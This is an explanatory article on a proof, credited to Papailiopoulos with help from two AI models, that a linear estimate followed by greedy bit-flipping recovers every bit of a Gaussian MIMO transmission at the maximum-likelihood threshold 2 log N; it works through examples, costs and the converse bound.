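# The AI-proved MIMO detector that recovers every bit at the maximum-likelihood threshold

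## The detection problem and what exact recovery means

MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) detection is the task of working out what several antennas sent at the same moment from the noisy mixture that several other antennas picked up. Mobile networks use MIMO widely. In early August 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos announced a proof that a fast detector recovers every bit of such a transmission at essentially the same signal-to-noise ratio as an exhaustive search through all possible messages. The proof gives a new guarantee for an old detector, which rounds a linear estimate to bits and then flips single bits as long as the fit improves. As far as Papailiopoulos knows, the best earlier guarantee for a fast detector in this setting needed twice the signal-to-noise ratio. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, found the proof, and *Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood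 Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) sets it out in full. Papailiopoulos is a professor on leave at Microsoft Research, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *US Professor Uses AI To Solve Wireless Problem That Stumped Researchers*. By 9 August the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 had described the problem as 25 years old in *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026).

### Why the receiver sees a mixture

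An ordinary radio link has one antenna at each end, and the receiver picks up one signal plus noise. A MIMO link has several antennas at each end, and the transmitting antennas all send different data on the same frequency at the same time. This raises the data rate without using more spectrum, but each receiving antenna picks up the sum of all the signals. Each path between a transmitting and a receiving antenna strengthens, weakens or inverts the signal. The paths to two receiving antennas differ, so their sums differ too, which makes it possible to separate the signals.

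Two antennas at each end are enough to show the difficulty. TU Berlin's *The MIMO Detection Problem*, a textbook introduction, has an exercise in which the first receiving antenna gets 1 times the first signal plus 0.6 times the second, while the other gets 0.3 times the first plus 0.9 times the second. Suppose each transmitting antenna sends one bit, as +1 or −1, and the receiver measures 1.4 and 0.3. Only four words are possible:

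| Word sent | Measurements without noise | Squared distance from (1.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.85 |
| (+1, −1) | (0.4, −0.6) | 1.81 |
| (−1, +1) | (−0.4, 0.6) | 3.33 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.6, −1.2) | 11.25 |

The word (+1, +1) fits best. A quicker method is to treat the measurements as two equations in two unknowns, solve them and round. The solution is about (1.5, −0.17), which rounds to (+1, −1), and that word fits about half as well. Solving the equations is fast because it ignores the constraint that the unknowns can only be +1 or −1, but here that makes the second bit differ from the best fit.

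### The model and the cost

The theorem concerns an idealised link with N bits and N received measurements:

$$y = \sqrt{\rho/N}\; H x^* + w$$

The transmitted word x* is a list of N signs. H is an N-by-N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is how strongly bit j reaches measurement i. Its entries are independent standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1), a common idealisation of a link whose signals scatter off many surfaces. The noise w consists of N more independent standard Gaussians. The receiver is given y, ρ and the exact H, although in practice it would estimate H from pilots, which are symbols agreed in advance.

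The factor √(ρ/N) makes ρ the average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of each measurement, whatever N is. Each entry of Hx* is a sum of N independent Gaussians, so its variance is N. Multiplying by √(ρ/N) changes that variance to ρ, and the noise has variance 1. Each bit supplies only 1/N of the signal power in any one measurement, but it appears in all N measurements, so its total received energy is also about ρ. Adding antennas at both ends therefore leaves each bit's energy about the same, but it exposes each bit to more interference and increases the number of bits that can be decoded incorrectly.

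The last column of the table above generalises to the *cost* of a candidate word x:

$$f(x) = \left\| y - \sqrt{\rho/N}\; H x \right\|^2$$

This is the squared distance between what the receiver measured and what it would have measured, without noise, if the transmitter had sent x. *Maximum-likelihood* (ML) detection chooses the word with the smallest f(x) among all 2^N candidates. Because w is Gaussian, the probability density of measuring y when the transmitter sent x is proportional to exp(−f(x)/2), so the chosen word is the one that makes the measurements most probable, which gives the method its name. If all words are equally likely beforehand, no detector gets the whole word right more often, so ML detection is the standard for judging other detectors.

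Subtracting the contribution of the transmitted word x* from y leaves the noise w, so f(x*) is the squared length of w, which is close to N rather than zero. ML detection fails when the noise gives some other word a lower value of f. More computing cannot correct this error, because the search has already found the word that minimizes f.

### All the bits, or nearly all

The *Hamming distance* between two words is the number of positions in which they differ. The *bit error rate* is the Hamming distance between the detector's output and the transmitted word, divided by N and averaged over many transmissions. *Exact recovery* is stricter because it requires a Hamming distance of zero, so a block fails whether it has one wrong bit or many.

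A detector with a very low bit error rate can still fail at exact recovery almost every time. If N = 10,000 and the detector gets one bit in a thousand wrong, an average block contains ten errors. If the errors are independent, a block has no errors with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, which is one block in 22,000. For 99 blocks in 100 to have no errors, the error rate would have to fall to about one bit in a million.

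An error rate that tends to zero as the system grows does not guarantee exact recovery. A detector that leaves √N bits wrong makes 100 errors at N = 10,000, or 1 per cent, and 1,000 errors at N = 1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. Papailiopoulos points out that average error rates of this sort cannot be used to distinguish zero errors from one, and much of the strongest earlier theory about large systems is about such averages. If every bit has the same chance p of being wrong, the expected number of errors per block is Np. Exact recovery follows if Np tends to zero, which requires p to shrink faster than 1/N.

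ML detection is meant to get the whole word right. TU Berlin lists it as a common mistake to think that it also minimises the bit error rate. To minimise bit errors, a receiver would decide each bit separately, adding up the probabilities of all the words that contain each value and choosing the more probable one. The two methods can disagree at low SNR but are practically indistinguishable at high SNR.

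A phone network doesn't need exact recovery from its detector, since an error-correcting code can fix scattered mistakes afterwards. Papailiopoulos deliberately leaves coding out. Without it, ρ has to rise with N, because at a fixed SNR each bit has some fixed chance of being wrong, and with enough bits some of them will be.

### Why nobody checks every word

The obvious way to carry out ML detection is to compute the likelihood of every candidate, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. For N = 20 there are about a million, which a computer can check quickly. For N = 64 there are 1.8 × 10^19, and a machine that checked a billion candidates a second would need 585 years. For N = 100 it would need 40 trillion years. For N = 10,000 the number of candidates has 3,011 digits.

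Real receivers run into trouble at much smaller sizes because they have so little time. For the most urgent traffic, total latency must stay under a millisecond. Real signals also have more possible values than plain signs. Each antenna sends a symbol from a *constellation*, a fixed set of signal values. 16-QAM has 16 values, so each symbol carries four bits, while a 256-QAM symbol carries eight. TU Berlin counts 65,536 candidates for four antennas using 16-QAM and 16,777,216 for six. For a 5G base station that receives four streams of 256-QAM, there are about 4.3 billion candidates for every resource element, the smallest unit of time and frequency in the 5G signal, and each slot contains thousands of resource elements.

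Good shortcuts exist at these sizes. Vijayan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Low-Complexity MIMO Detection via Structured Reduced-Search Enumeration*, simulated links with up to eight antennas at each end and came close to full ML performance with lists at most eight times as long as the constellation. These simulations are useful evidence about links of that size, but settling whether any shortcut stays close to ML performance as N grows requires a theorem.

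In such theorems, an algorithm usually counts as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of N. The detector in Papailiopoulos's theorem needs on the order of N³ arithmetic operations. For N = 10,000, that is 10^12 operations, up to a constant factor, which a modern processor can handle routinely.

### Hard channels and random channels

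For arbitrary channels, it is very unlikely that any algorithm can always find the lowest-cost word in polynomial time. In *Computational complexity of optimum multiuser detection* (1989), Verdú proved that a problem with the same mathematics is NP-hard. In that problem, many users share a channel by code-division multiple access (CDMA), each with an assigned waveform, and the receiver has to find the combination of symbols that best explains the sum. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every NP-complete problem, including the travelling salesman problem, and the survey *Fifty Years of MIMO Detection* (2015) notes that no such method is widely believed to exist. The survey also classes MIMO detection as a case of closest lattice-point search, which means finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location. That general problem has been known to be NP-hard since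 1981.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm is both fast and correct for every matrix H and every vector y. But a proof of hardness can rely on one contrived family of inputs, so it doesn't show how common hard inputs are. With a Gaussian channel, a detector may fail on some matrices, as long as they are rare enough. Here y is also always the channel's output for a transmitted word, plus noise, whereas in the worst case it can be any vector, even one far from anything a transmitter could produce.

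Detection is easy when the columns of H are at right angles to one another. The cost function then splits into N separate terms, one for each bit, and the receiver finds the ML word by correlating y with each column and taking the sign. On a large Gaussian matrix, the same method gets roughly 16 per cent of the bits wrong even with no noise. Any two columns of such a matrix are nearly at right angles, but each column's small overlaps with the N − 1 others add up to interference about as strong as the bit's own signal.

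Detection over a random channel isn't trivial, but Verdú's theorem doesn't show that it's hard. Randomness doesn't guarantee that a problem is easy, either. Lattice-based cryptography depends on the belief that no fast algorithm can solve certain random systems of noisy linear equations. The Gaussian case therefore had to be settled separately. Papailiopoulos asked whether a polynomial-time detector can recover the entire transmitted word at the SNR at which exhaustive ML detection first succeeds.

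To first order, the fast detector starts to recover every bit at the same SNR as maximum-likelihood (ML) detection. In this model, ML detection starts to succeed when the SNR ρ is near 2 log N, where log is the natural logarithm. For N = 10,000, that is about 18.4, or 12.7 decibels. At ρ = 2 log N and above, the probability that the fast detector gets any bit wrong tends to zero as N grows, even for the least favourable transmitted word. Slightly below 2 log N, ML detection itself fails with probability tending to one. The gap between the SNR where the fast detector provably works and the SNR where ML detection provably fails grows far more slowly than log N, so the ratio of these two SNRs tends to one.

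## The two-stage detector, step by step

The detector that reaches the ML threshold takes the measurements y, the channel matrix H and the SNR ρ, and returns a word of N signs. Papailiopoulos defines it by these steps:

1. Compute the linear estimate b, using the formula below.
2. Set each bit of x to the sign of the matching entry of b. A zero counts as +1.
3. For every bit i, compute the *gain* Δᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾), where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is x with bit i flipped.
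4. If the largest gain is below 1/N, return x.
5. Otherwise flip the bit with the largest gain, taking the lowest-numbered bit in a tie. Return x if the total number of flips has reached 4N⌈log₂ N⌉, and go back to step 3 if it has not.

Steps 1 and 2 make up stage 1, and the loop from step 3 to step 5 is stage 2. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

### Stage 1: a linear estimate, rounded to signs

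The formula for the estimate is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{N}{\rho}}\left(H^{\mathsf T}H + \frac{N}{\rho}\,I\right)^{-1} H^{\mathsf T}y$$

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. It is easiest to read from right to left.

The product Hᵀy correlates the measurements with each column of H. Engineers call this operation the matched filter. Column j is the pattern that bit j leaves across the N measurements, so entry j of Hᵀy tends to be positive if bit j was +1 and negative if it was −1. Taking signs at this point would get roughly 16 per cent of the bits wrong on a large Gaussian channel, because of interference from the other bits.

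The inverse removes most of that interference. Substituting the model for y gives Hᵀy = √(ρ/N) HᵀHx* + Hᵀw, so the matrix HᵀH mixes the bits. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the columns of H, each close to N, and its other entries are the overlaps between those columns, typically of size √N. Multiplying by the inverse of HᵀH alone would cancel the interference completely. This method is called *zero-forcing*, and for an invertible square H it means solving the N equations as if there were no noise.

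Zero-forcing fails because it amplifies the noise in directions that H barely stretches. In a direction where H multiplies squared lengths by λ, zero-forcing returns that component of x* plus noise with standard deviation √(N/(ρλ)), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The average λ is N, but a large square Gaussian matrix nearly always has some directions in which λ is tiny.

Adding N/ρ to the diagonal before inverting limits how much the noise is amplified. In each direction, the estimate keeps a fraction λ/(λ + N/ρ) of the signal, and the noise has standard deviation √(Nλ/ρ)/(λ + N/ρ), which is at most 1/2. At N = 10,000 and ρ = 18.4, N/ρ is about 543. A direction with the average λ keeps 95 per cent of its signal. A direction with λ = 5 keeps about 1 per cent, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 10 under zero-forcing. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold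 Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) writes the extra term as the ratio of noise to signal energy and gives the same reason for including it, that a poorly conditioned channel would otherwise amplify the noise too much.

The factor √(N/ρ) at the front undoes the scaling in the model, so the entries of b estimate +1 and −1 directly. It is positive, so it cannot change any sign, and a receiver could leave it out. Papailiopoulos keeps it because the proof measures the squared distance between b and x*.

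The result is the *linear minimum mean-square-error* (LMMSE) estimate. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, no other linear function of y has a smaller average squared error. The theorem assumes nothing about how the transmitter chose the word. For a fixed word, the same formula is a ridge estimate, a standard tool in regression.

The calculation so far has ignored that every unknown is +1 or −1. Rounding applies this constraint to each coordinate separately, which is how *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes linear estimators in general. So rounding bit 2 to +1 does not improve the estimate of bit 1. The proof only needs the rounded word to have a small fraction of wrong bits, which stage 2 has to correct.

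### Stage 2: one flip at a time

The gain of bit i compares the current word with the same word after bit i is flipped. It is positive exactly when the flip would fit the measurements better. The search now uses the constraint that stage 1 ignored, because it evaluates each bit with every other bit set to +1 or −1.

The detector has no access to x*, so it chooses which bit to flip by gain alone. It can flip a bit that was already right, so the number of wrong bits can rise for a while even though the objective falls with every flip.

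This is a form of likelihood-ascent search (LAS), since lowering f raises the likelihood. *The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* (2024) covers versions that may change several bits in one step. In *Large MIMO Detection* (2008), Vardhan, Mohammed and colleagues had already started a one-bit search from the MMSE estimate. The version they simulated checked the bits in turn, whereas the search here compares all N gains and takes the largest.

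The 1/N rule stops the search when any remaining improvement from a flip is tiny, slightly before the point where no flip helps at all. At N = 10,000 the minimum improvement required is 0.0001, while correcting a lone wrong bit lowers the objective by about 4ρ on average, or 74 at the threshold.

Every flip lowers the cost by at least 1/N, so the search must end, but it could take about N² flips from a starting cost of about N, and an unusual channel could make the starting cost much higher. The cap limits the running time for every possible input. At N = 10,000, log₂ N rounds up to 14, so the cap is 560,000 flips. The receiver can find the rounded logarithm by doubling 1 until the result reaches N and counting the doublings.

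Papailiopoulos proves that neither rule ends a good run too soon once N is large enough. In such a run, every wrong word on the path has a flip that gains far more than 1/N, and the search reaches x* in fewer than 4N log N flips. The cap is higher than this because it uses the base-2 logarithm, which is 1.44 times the natural one.

### Two bits worked by hand

Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that √(ρ/N) and N/ρ both equal 1 and the scale factors disappear. Let

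$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x^* = (1, 1),\qquad y = (1.3,\ 2.7).$$

Without noise the measurements would have been (2, 1), so the noise is (−0.7, 1.7). Both bits affect the first measurement, and only bit 2 affects the second.

For stage 1, Hᵀy is (1.3, 4.0), and HᵀH + I has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The estimate therefore solves

$$2b_1 + b_2 = 1.3,\qquad b_1 + 3b_2 = 4.0,$$

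which gives b = (−0.02, 1.34). Its signs are (−1, 1), so the first bit is wrong, though only just.

The error comes from the noise on bit 2. Zero-forcing would use the measurement 2.7 as the value of bit 2 and subtract it from 1.3, leaving −1.4 for bit 1. The extra term in LMMSE raises that estimate to −0.02, which is close to zero but still negative. The matched filter alone would have given the right signs in this example.

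The costs of the four words are:

| Word x | Residual y − Hx | Cost f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), the output of stage 1 | (1.3, 1.7) | 4.58 |
| (1, 1), the transmitted word | (−0.7, 1.7) | 3.38 |
| (1, −1) | (1.3, 3.7) | 15.38 |
| (−1, −1) | (3.3, 3.7) | 24.58 |

From (−1, 1), flipping bit 1 gains 4.58 − 3.38 = 1.20, and flipping bit 2 gains 4.58 − 24.58 = −20.00. The larger gain exceeds 1/N = 0.5, so the detector flips bit 1 and arrives at (1, 1). From there the gains are −1.20 and −12.00. Neither reaches 0.5, so the detector stops at the transmitted word after one flip, out of a maximum of 8.

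Stage 2 corrects bit 1 because it treats bit 2 as exactly +1, whereas zero-forcing used 2.7. Subtracting 1 from the first measurement leaves 0.3, which is positive and so favours +1 for bit 1.

Small changes to the first measurement make the detector fail in two different ways. If it is 0.9 instead of 1.3, stage 1 again returns (−1, 1), but that word now has a squared error of 3.70, compared with 4.10 for the transmitted word. The detector keeps (−1, 1), and ML detection would make the same mistake. If the first measurement is 1.1, the transmitted word has the lower squared error by 0.40. ML detection would find it, but the fast detector keeps the wrong bit because its stopping rule requires a gain of 0.5. This second failure matters less as N grows because the required gain shrinks.

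The example shows how the detector works but proves nothing about large N. There are only four possible words, and the detector's two rounds of gains already cover all of them, so it saves no work over exhaustive search.

### Counting the operations

Stage 1 takes O(N³) arithmetic operations, meaning at most some constant times N³. Forming HᵀH takes about N³ of them, because it has N² entries, each a sum of N products that takes about 2N operations, and symmetry halves the work. The receiver can solve the linear system directly instead of computing the inverse. Cholesky factorisation, the standard method for symmetric systems of this kind, adds about N³/3 operations. For N = 10,000, the total is around 1.3 × 10¹² operations.

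Iterative solvers can reduce the work of solving the linear system to the order of N² operations per step. *Cluster-Aware Two-Stage Method for Fast Iterative MIMO Detection in LEO Satellite Communications* (2025) warns that one classical method of this kind converges slowly, or even diverges, on an ill-conditioned matrix. The added N/ρ helps here too. For a large Gaussian channel, the eigenvalues of HᵀH run from almost zero to about 4N, so after the addition the largest is only about 4ρ + 1 times the smallest, or 75 times at N = 10,000 and the threshold SNR. But stage 2 in its published form also uses HᵀH, and forming that matrix already takes on the order of N³ operations.

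Stage 2 would be expensive if the detector computed every cost afresh. One cost takes about N² operations, so N neighbours would take N³ for each flip. The detector avoids this by keeping a running vector of correlations. Write a = √(ρ/N) and G = HᵀH, and let

$$q = H^{\mathsf T}(y - aHx).$$

Entry j of q is the correlation between column j and the *residual*, the part of the measurements that the current word leaves unexplained. Flipping bit j changes the residual by 2axⱼ times column j, and expanding the square gives the gain:

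$$\Delta_j(x) = -4a\,x_j q_j - 4a^2 G_{jj}.$$

Once q and the diagonal of G are in memory, each gain takes a handful of operations. When the detector flips bit i, whose old sign was s, it updates q by adding one column of G:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + 2as\,G_{:,i}.$$

In the two-bit example, q starts at (1.3, 3.0), and the formula gives gains of 1.20 and −20.00, as before. Flipping bit 1 from −1 subtracts 2 × (1, 1) from q, so the detector can compute the new gains without another matrix multiplication. The new q is (−0.7, 1.0), and the new gains are −1.20 and −12.00.

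The update, the N new gains and the search for the largest each take O(N) operations. The cap allows O(N log N) flips, so stage 2 takes O(N² log N) operations. At N = 10,000, a run that used every permitted flip would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, less than 3 per cent of the number in stage 1. Choosing the best flip instead of the first good one therefore adds little computation. Vardhan and colleagues use the same kind of update, but they relied on simulations for the number of steps, which on average grew linearly with the number of antennas.

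### The exact statement of the guarantee

Write x̂ for the word that the detector returns. Theorem 2.1(a) in Papailiopoulos's paper states that

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\ \sup_{\substack{x^*\in\{\pm1\}^N\\ \rho\,\ge\,2\log N}}\ \mathbb{P}_{H,w}\{\hat x\neq x^*\} = 0,$$

and that the worst-case cost of the detector is O(N³) unit-cost exact-real arithmetic operations.

The probability is over random draws of the channel H and the noise w, with the word and the SNR held fixed. The supremum (sup) is then the worst case over all words and all SNRs at or above 2 log N. The limit alone does not give the failure probability for any particular N.

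The failure probability is the same for all 2^N words because reversing the signs of some columns of a Gaussian matrix leaves its distribution unchanged. The right choice of columns turns any transmitted word into the word of all +1s.

The supremum stands outside the probability, so the bound applies to each word separately, and a single draw of the channel and noise may not work for every word at once. Suppose that at N = 64 each word had a failure probability of one in a million. There are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ words, so the detector would fail on about 18 trillion of them in an average draw. The transmitter sends only one word, and the chance that it is among these is one in a million.

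"Unit-cost exact-real" describes an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly and performs each addition, multiplication, division or comparison in one step. Real processors round their results, and the theorem does not cover finite-precision arithmetic.

### A correct answer without a certificate

A successful run returns the transmitted word, but the detector does not prove that this word is the ML minimiser. When it stops under the 1/N rule, it has shown only that no single flip would gain 1/N or more. At N = 10,000, even a run that used all 560,000 flips would compare fewer than six billion of the 2^N words.

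The proof doesn't supply the missing comparison either. It controls the objective values of words within a certain Hamming distance of x* and shows that the search stays among those words. A more distant word could still have a lower objective value than x*. In that case, ML detection would return the wrong word even though the fast detector would return the transmitted one.

When all words are equally likely, ML detection fails no more often than the fast detector, whose failure probability tends to zero. Papailiopoulos concludes that the two return the same word with probability tending to one, though this does not guarantee that they agree on a given run.

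The receiver also cannot tell from the final cost whether every bit is correct. At N = 10,000, the cost of the transmitted word averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. One wrong bit typically adds about 74, well within that variation. To check a block, the receiver would need redundancy in the data, such as a checksum, and the uncoded model has none.

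## Why the threshold lies at 2 log N

On a large Gaussian channel, ML detection fails when another word fits the received signal better than the transmitted word does. The words most likely to do this are the *one-bit neighbours* of the transmitted word, the N words that differ from it in exactly one position. A short calculation with these neighbours gives both the threshold and the main correction to it.

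### When one wrong bit fits better

Write hᵢ for column i of H, and take the transmitted word to be all +1s, which the symmetry of the Gaussian channel allows. The residual at the transmitted word is just the noise w. Flipping bit i changes it to w + 2√(ρ/N) hᵢ, so the neighbour's *excess cost*, its cost minus that of the transmitted word, is

$$f(x^{*(i)}) - f(x^*) = 4\left[\frac{\rho}{N}\|h_i\|^2 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;h_i^{\mathsf T}w\right].$$

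The first term is the penalty for predicting the wrong signal. It is always positive, and it is about 4ρ because the squared length of a column is close to N. The second term measures how closely the noise lines up with column i. For a given column, it is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 4√ρ. The neighbour fits better than the truth when the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first, which means it must fall at least 4ρ/(4√ρ) = √ρ standard deviations below zero. The probability of that is about Q(√ρ), where Q(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

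At N = 10,000 and ρ = 18.4, the penalty is about 74 and the noise term has a standard deviation of about 17. A given neighbour fits the received signal better than the true bits only if the noise is at least 4.3 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 9 times in a million. With 10,000 neighbours, the expected number that fit better is about 0.09.

Q(√ρ) is also the error probability of an interference-free link that sends a single bit with energy ρ. So, in this approximation, the other N − 1 bits do not make ML detection of any one bit less reliable. An older theorem of Tse and Verdú, described in *On Optimum Asymptotic Multiuser Efficiency of Randomly Spread CDMA* (Sedaghat, Müller and Marvasti, 2014), gives a similar result for large CDMA systems with random waveforms and a fixed ratio of users to measurements. As the noise vanishes, the optimum detector's error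 rate for each user falls at the same exponential rate as if nobody else were transmitting. The theorem takes the noise to zero at a fixed system size before letting the system grow, so it cannot locate a threshold at which ρ and N grow together.

### From one neighbour to N of them

The expected number of better neighbours is about N Q(√ρ). For large t, Q(t) is close to the Gaussian density at t divided by t, which gives

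$$N\,Q(\sqrt{\rho}) \approx N \cdot e^{-\rho/2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\rho}}.$$

ML detection goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success as this number falls from well above one to well below one. Setting the number equal to one and taking logarithms gives ρ = 2 log N − log(2πρ).

The 2 comes from the exponential factor, since e^(−ρ/2) equals 1/N exactly when ρ = 2 log N. The square root supplies the correction. Putting ρ ≈ 2 log N into log(2πρ) turns it into log log N + log 4π, so

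$$\rho = 2\log N - \log\log N + O(1),$$

where O(1) stands for a term that stays bounded as N grows. Here it is close to −log 4π, or about −2.5.

The correction vanishes relative to 2 log N as N grows, but slowly. For N = 1,000, the expected number of better neighbours is one at ρ ≈ 9.5, which is 69 per cent of 2 log N. For N = 1,000,000, it is one at ρ ≈ 22.6, or 82 per cent.

Theory for approximate message passing (AMP), a family of iterative estimators, predicts the same scale and correction. Hu and Lu found a similar log log term in *The Limiting Poisson Law of Massive MIMO Detection with Box Relaxation* (2020) for a detector that lets each unknown take any value between −1 and 1 before rounding. They proved that near this detector's threshold, which is higher, the number of wrong bits follows a Poisson distribution, as happens when many possible errors are each rare and nearly independent.

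At ρ = 2 log N itself, the factors N and e^(−ρ/2) cancel, and the expected number of better neighbours is about 1/√(4π log N):

| N | 2 log N | In decibels | Better neighbours, large-N formula | Better neighbours, with varying column lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 11.4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 12.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 14.4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

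These values are calculated, not simulated. Those in the last column do not assume that every column of H has squared length N. Bits with short columns are easier to get wrong, and they raise the average by more than bits with long columns lower it. The exact expected number is N times the probability that a Student's t variable with N degrees of freedom exceeds √ρ. The effect of varying column lengths is noticeable at N = 64 and negligible for large N, where the simple formula is instead slightly too high.

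Even exhaustive search improves very slowly as N grows along the line ρ = 2 log N. N would need 346 digits for the expected number of better neighbours to fall to 0.01. Raising the SNR is far more effective. At N = 1,000, an extra 1.25 decibels takes ρ from 13.8 to 18.4 and cuts the expected number from 0.11 to just under 0.01.

The table does not give ML detection's failure rate at small sizes, because words with several wrong bits can also cause failure. At N = 64 and ρ = 8.3, the expected number of better words with exactly two wrong bits is about 0.13, nearly as many as with one. Words with several wrong bits matter less in large systems. If the columns of H were exactly at right angles, the cost would split into one term for each bit, so a word with several wrong bits could have a lower cost than the transmitted word only if at least one of its flips lowered the cost by itself. A large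 Gaussian matrix is close enough to this that single flips plausibly set the threshold. Proving that detection succeeds requires a count over larger sets of errors.

### Earlier proofs that ML detection succeeds above 2 log N

This half of the threshold is not new, and Papailiopoulos doesn't claim it. Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues (2009), in *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling*, were designing a detector that wanders randomly among candidate words, and they needed to know at what SNR the ML word would be the transmitted one. They used the same model, with the same normalisation. For a word with k wrong bits, they bounded the probability that it fits at least as well as the truth by

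$$\left(1+\frac{\rho k}{N}\right)^{-N/2}.$$

They then multiplied by the number of such words and summed over k. This is a union bound, which works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The k = 1 term is roughly N e^(−ρ/2), and they stated as a lemma that the probability that ML detection fails tends to zero if ρ > 2 log N. They only sketched the proof, for lack of space.

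The sketch does not quite prove the lemma, because its bound on each word lacks the factor 1/√(2πρ). At ρ = 2 log N, only that factor makes the k = 1 term shrink as N grows. Without it the term stays near 1, which is too large to be a useful bound on a probability. At N = 64 the term is 1.28. In *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems*, Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues (2013) restated the condition as ρ > 2 log N + f(N), where f(N) must tend to infinity but can do so arbitrarily slowly. Adding f(N) makes the k = 1 term tend to zero.

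Papailiopoulos keeps the missing factor, so the new theorem holds even when ρ is exactly 2 log N. Its guarantee also applies to ML detection at that point, since ML detection fails no more often than the fast detector.

Papailiopoulos had worked on this threshold sixteen years earlier with Babak Hassibi and Alexandros Dimakis. The abstract of their *MCMC methods for integer least-squares problems* (2010) states that, for ML detection's error probability to vanish, the SNR "must scale at least as" 2 log N plus a term that tends to infinity. Read literally, this is a necessary condition, and the new theorem shows that it is too strong, since ML detection succeeds at 2 log N with nothing added. The union bound could not have established a necessary condition, because it only gives an upper limit on the error probability, and the true probability may be much smaller. Proving that ML detection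 fails below the threshold requires a separate argument.

### The proof that it fails below

That argument is the *converse*, part (b) of Theorem 2.1 in Papailiopoulos's paper. Take any sequence s_N that tends to infinity more slowly than log N, and let

$$\rho_0 = 2\log N - \log\log N - s_N.$$

Then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\ \sup_{\substack{x^*\in\{\pm1\}^N\\ 0<\rho\le\rho_0}}\ \mathbb{P}_{H,w}\{x^*\text{ is an ML minimiser of } f\} = 0.$$

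For every transmitted word and every SNR up to ρ₀, ML detection fails with probability tending to one. The proof uses only the transmitted word's neighbours, because ML detection fails if even one of them has a higher likelihood than the transmitted word.

The expected number of better neighbours, N Q(√ρ), is large in this range, but that doesn't guarantee that there is usually at least one. All N comparisons share the same noise vector, so the proof has to rule out the possibility that a few noise vectors produce nearly all the better neighbours while most produce none.

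It first reduces the whole range of SNRs to a single value. Dividing the bracket in the excess-cost formula by √ρ leaves

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\|h_i\|^2}{N}+\frac{h_i^{\mathsf T}w}{\sqrt N},$$

which can only increase with ρ. If it is negative at ρ₀, it is negative at every lower SNR for the same channel and noise. A neighbour that wins at ρ₀ therefore wins everywhere below, and the rest of the proof can work at ρ₀.

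Next, hold the noise vector fixed and let only the channel be random. Let g = hᵢᵀw/‖w‖, the component of column i along the direction of the noise. Gaussian columns have no preferred direction, so g is a standard Gaussian variable whichever w was fixed. The neighbour wins exactly when

$$g < -\sqrt{\frac{\rho_0}{N}}\;\frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\|w\|}.$$

If both squared lengths were exactly N, the right-hand side would be −√ρ₀, as in the rough calculation. The proof allows the noise's squared length to fall below N, and the column's to exceed N, each by a fraction of at most N^(−1/4). For large N, any g below −(1 + 5N^(−1/4))√ρ₀ is then low enough.

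Papailiopoulos counts only the values of g in a short interval just beyond that point, of width 1/√ρ₀. The probability of landing in an interval is at least its width times the lowest density in it. The lowest density is at the far end, roughly √ρ₀ + 1/√ρ₀ from zero. The square of that distance is about ρ₀ + 2, and since the Gaussian density φ(t) is proportional to e^(−t²/2), the extra 2 costs a factor of e. The probability that a given neighbour wins is therefore at least about

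$$p = \frac{1}{e}\cdot\frac{\varphi(\sqrt{\rho_0})}{\sqrt{\rho_0}}.$$

Apart from the 1/e, this is the same as the estimate Q(√ρ₀). The 1/√ρ₀ comes from the interval's width and leads to the log log N term, so a bound without the 1/√ρ₀ would have given a weaker result.

Because g and the length of the column are not independent, the proof subtracts the probability that the column is too long, which is at most 2e^(−√N/8). For large N this is tiny compared with p, which is of order 1/N apart from the effect of s_N.

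With the noise fixed, each neighbour's test depends on its own column of H, and the columns are independent. This deals with the shared noise. The chance that none of the N neighbours wins is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). Substituting the formula for ρ₀ gives

$$N\,\frac{\varphi(\sqrt{\rho_0})}{\sqrt{\rho_0}} \approx \frac{e^{s_N/2}}{\sqrt{4\pi}}.$$

The − log log N in ρ₀ cancels the square root of log N, leaving only s_N. Because s_N tends to infinity, so does Np, and the chance that no neighbour fits the received signal better than the transmitted vector tends to zero. The bound holds for every noise vector except unusually short ones, which have probability at most 2e^(−√N/8), so the proof is complete.

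The bound is useful only when the slack s_N is fairly large. For e^(−Np) to fall to 1 per cent, s_N must be about 7.6. The margins for column and noise length are also large. At N = 10,000, 5N^(−1/4) is 0.5, so the interval starts at 1.5√ρ₀ instead of √ρ₀, where the Gaussian density is far lower. The margin shrinks to half a per cent only at N = 10¹². For systems of practical size, N Q(√ρ) is a better guide than the constants in the proof.

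### No detector does better

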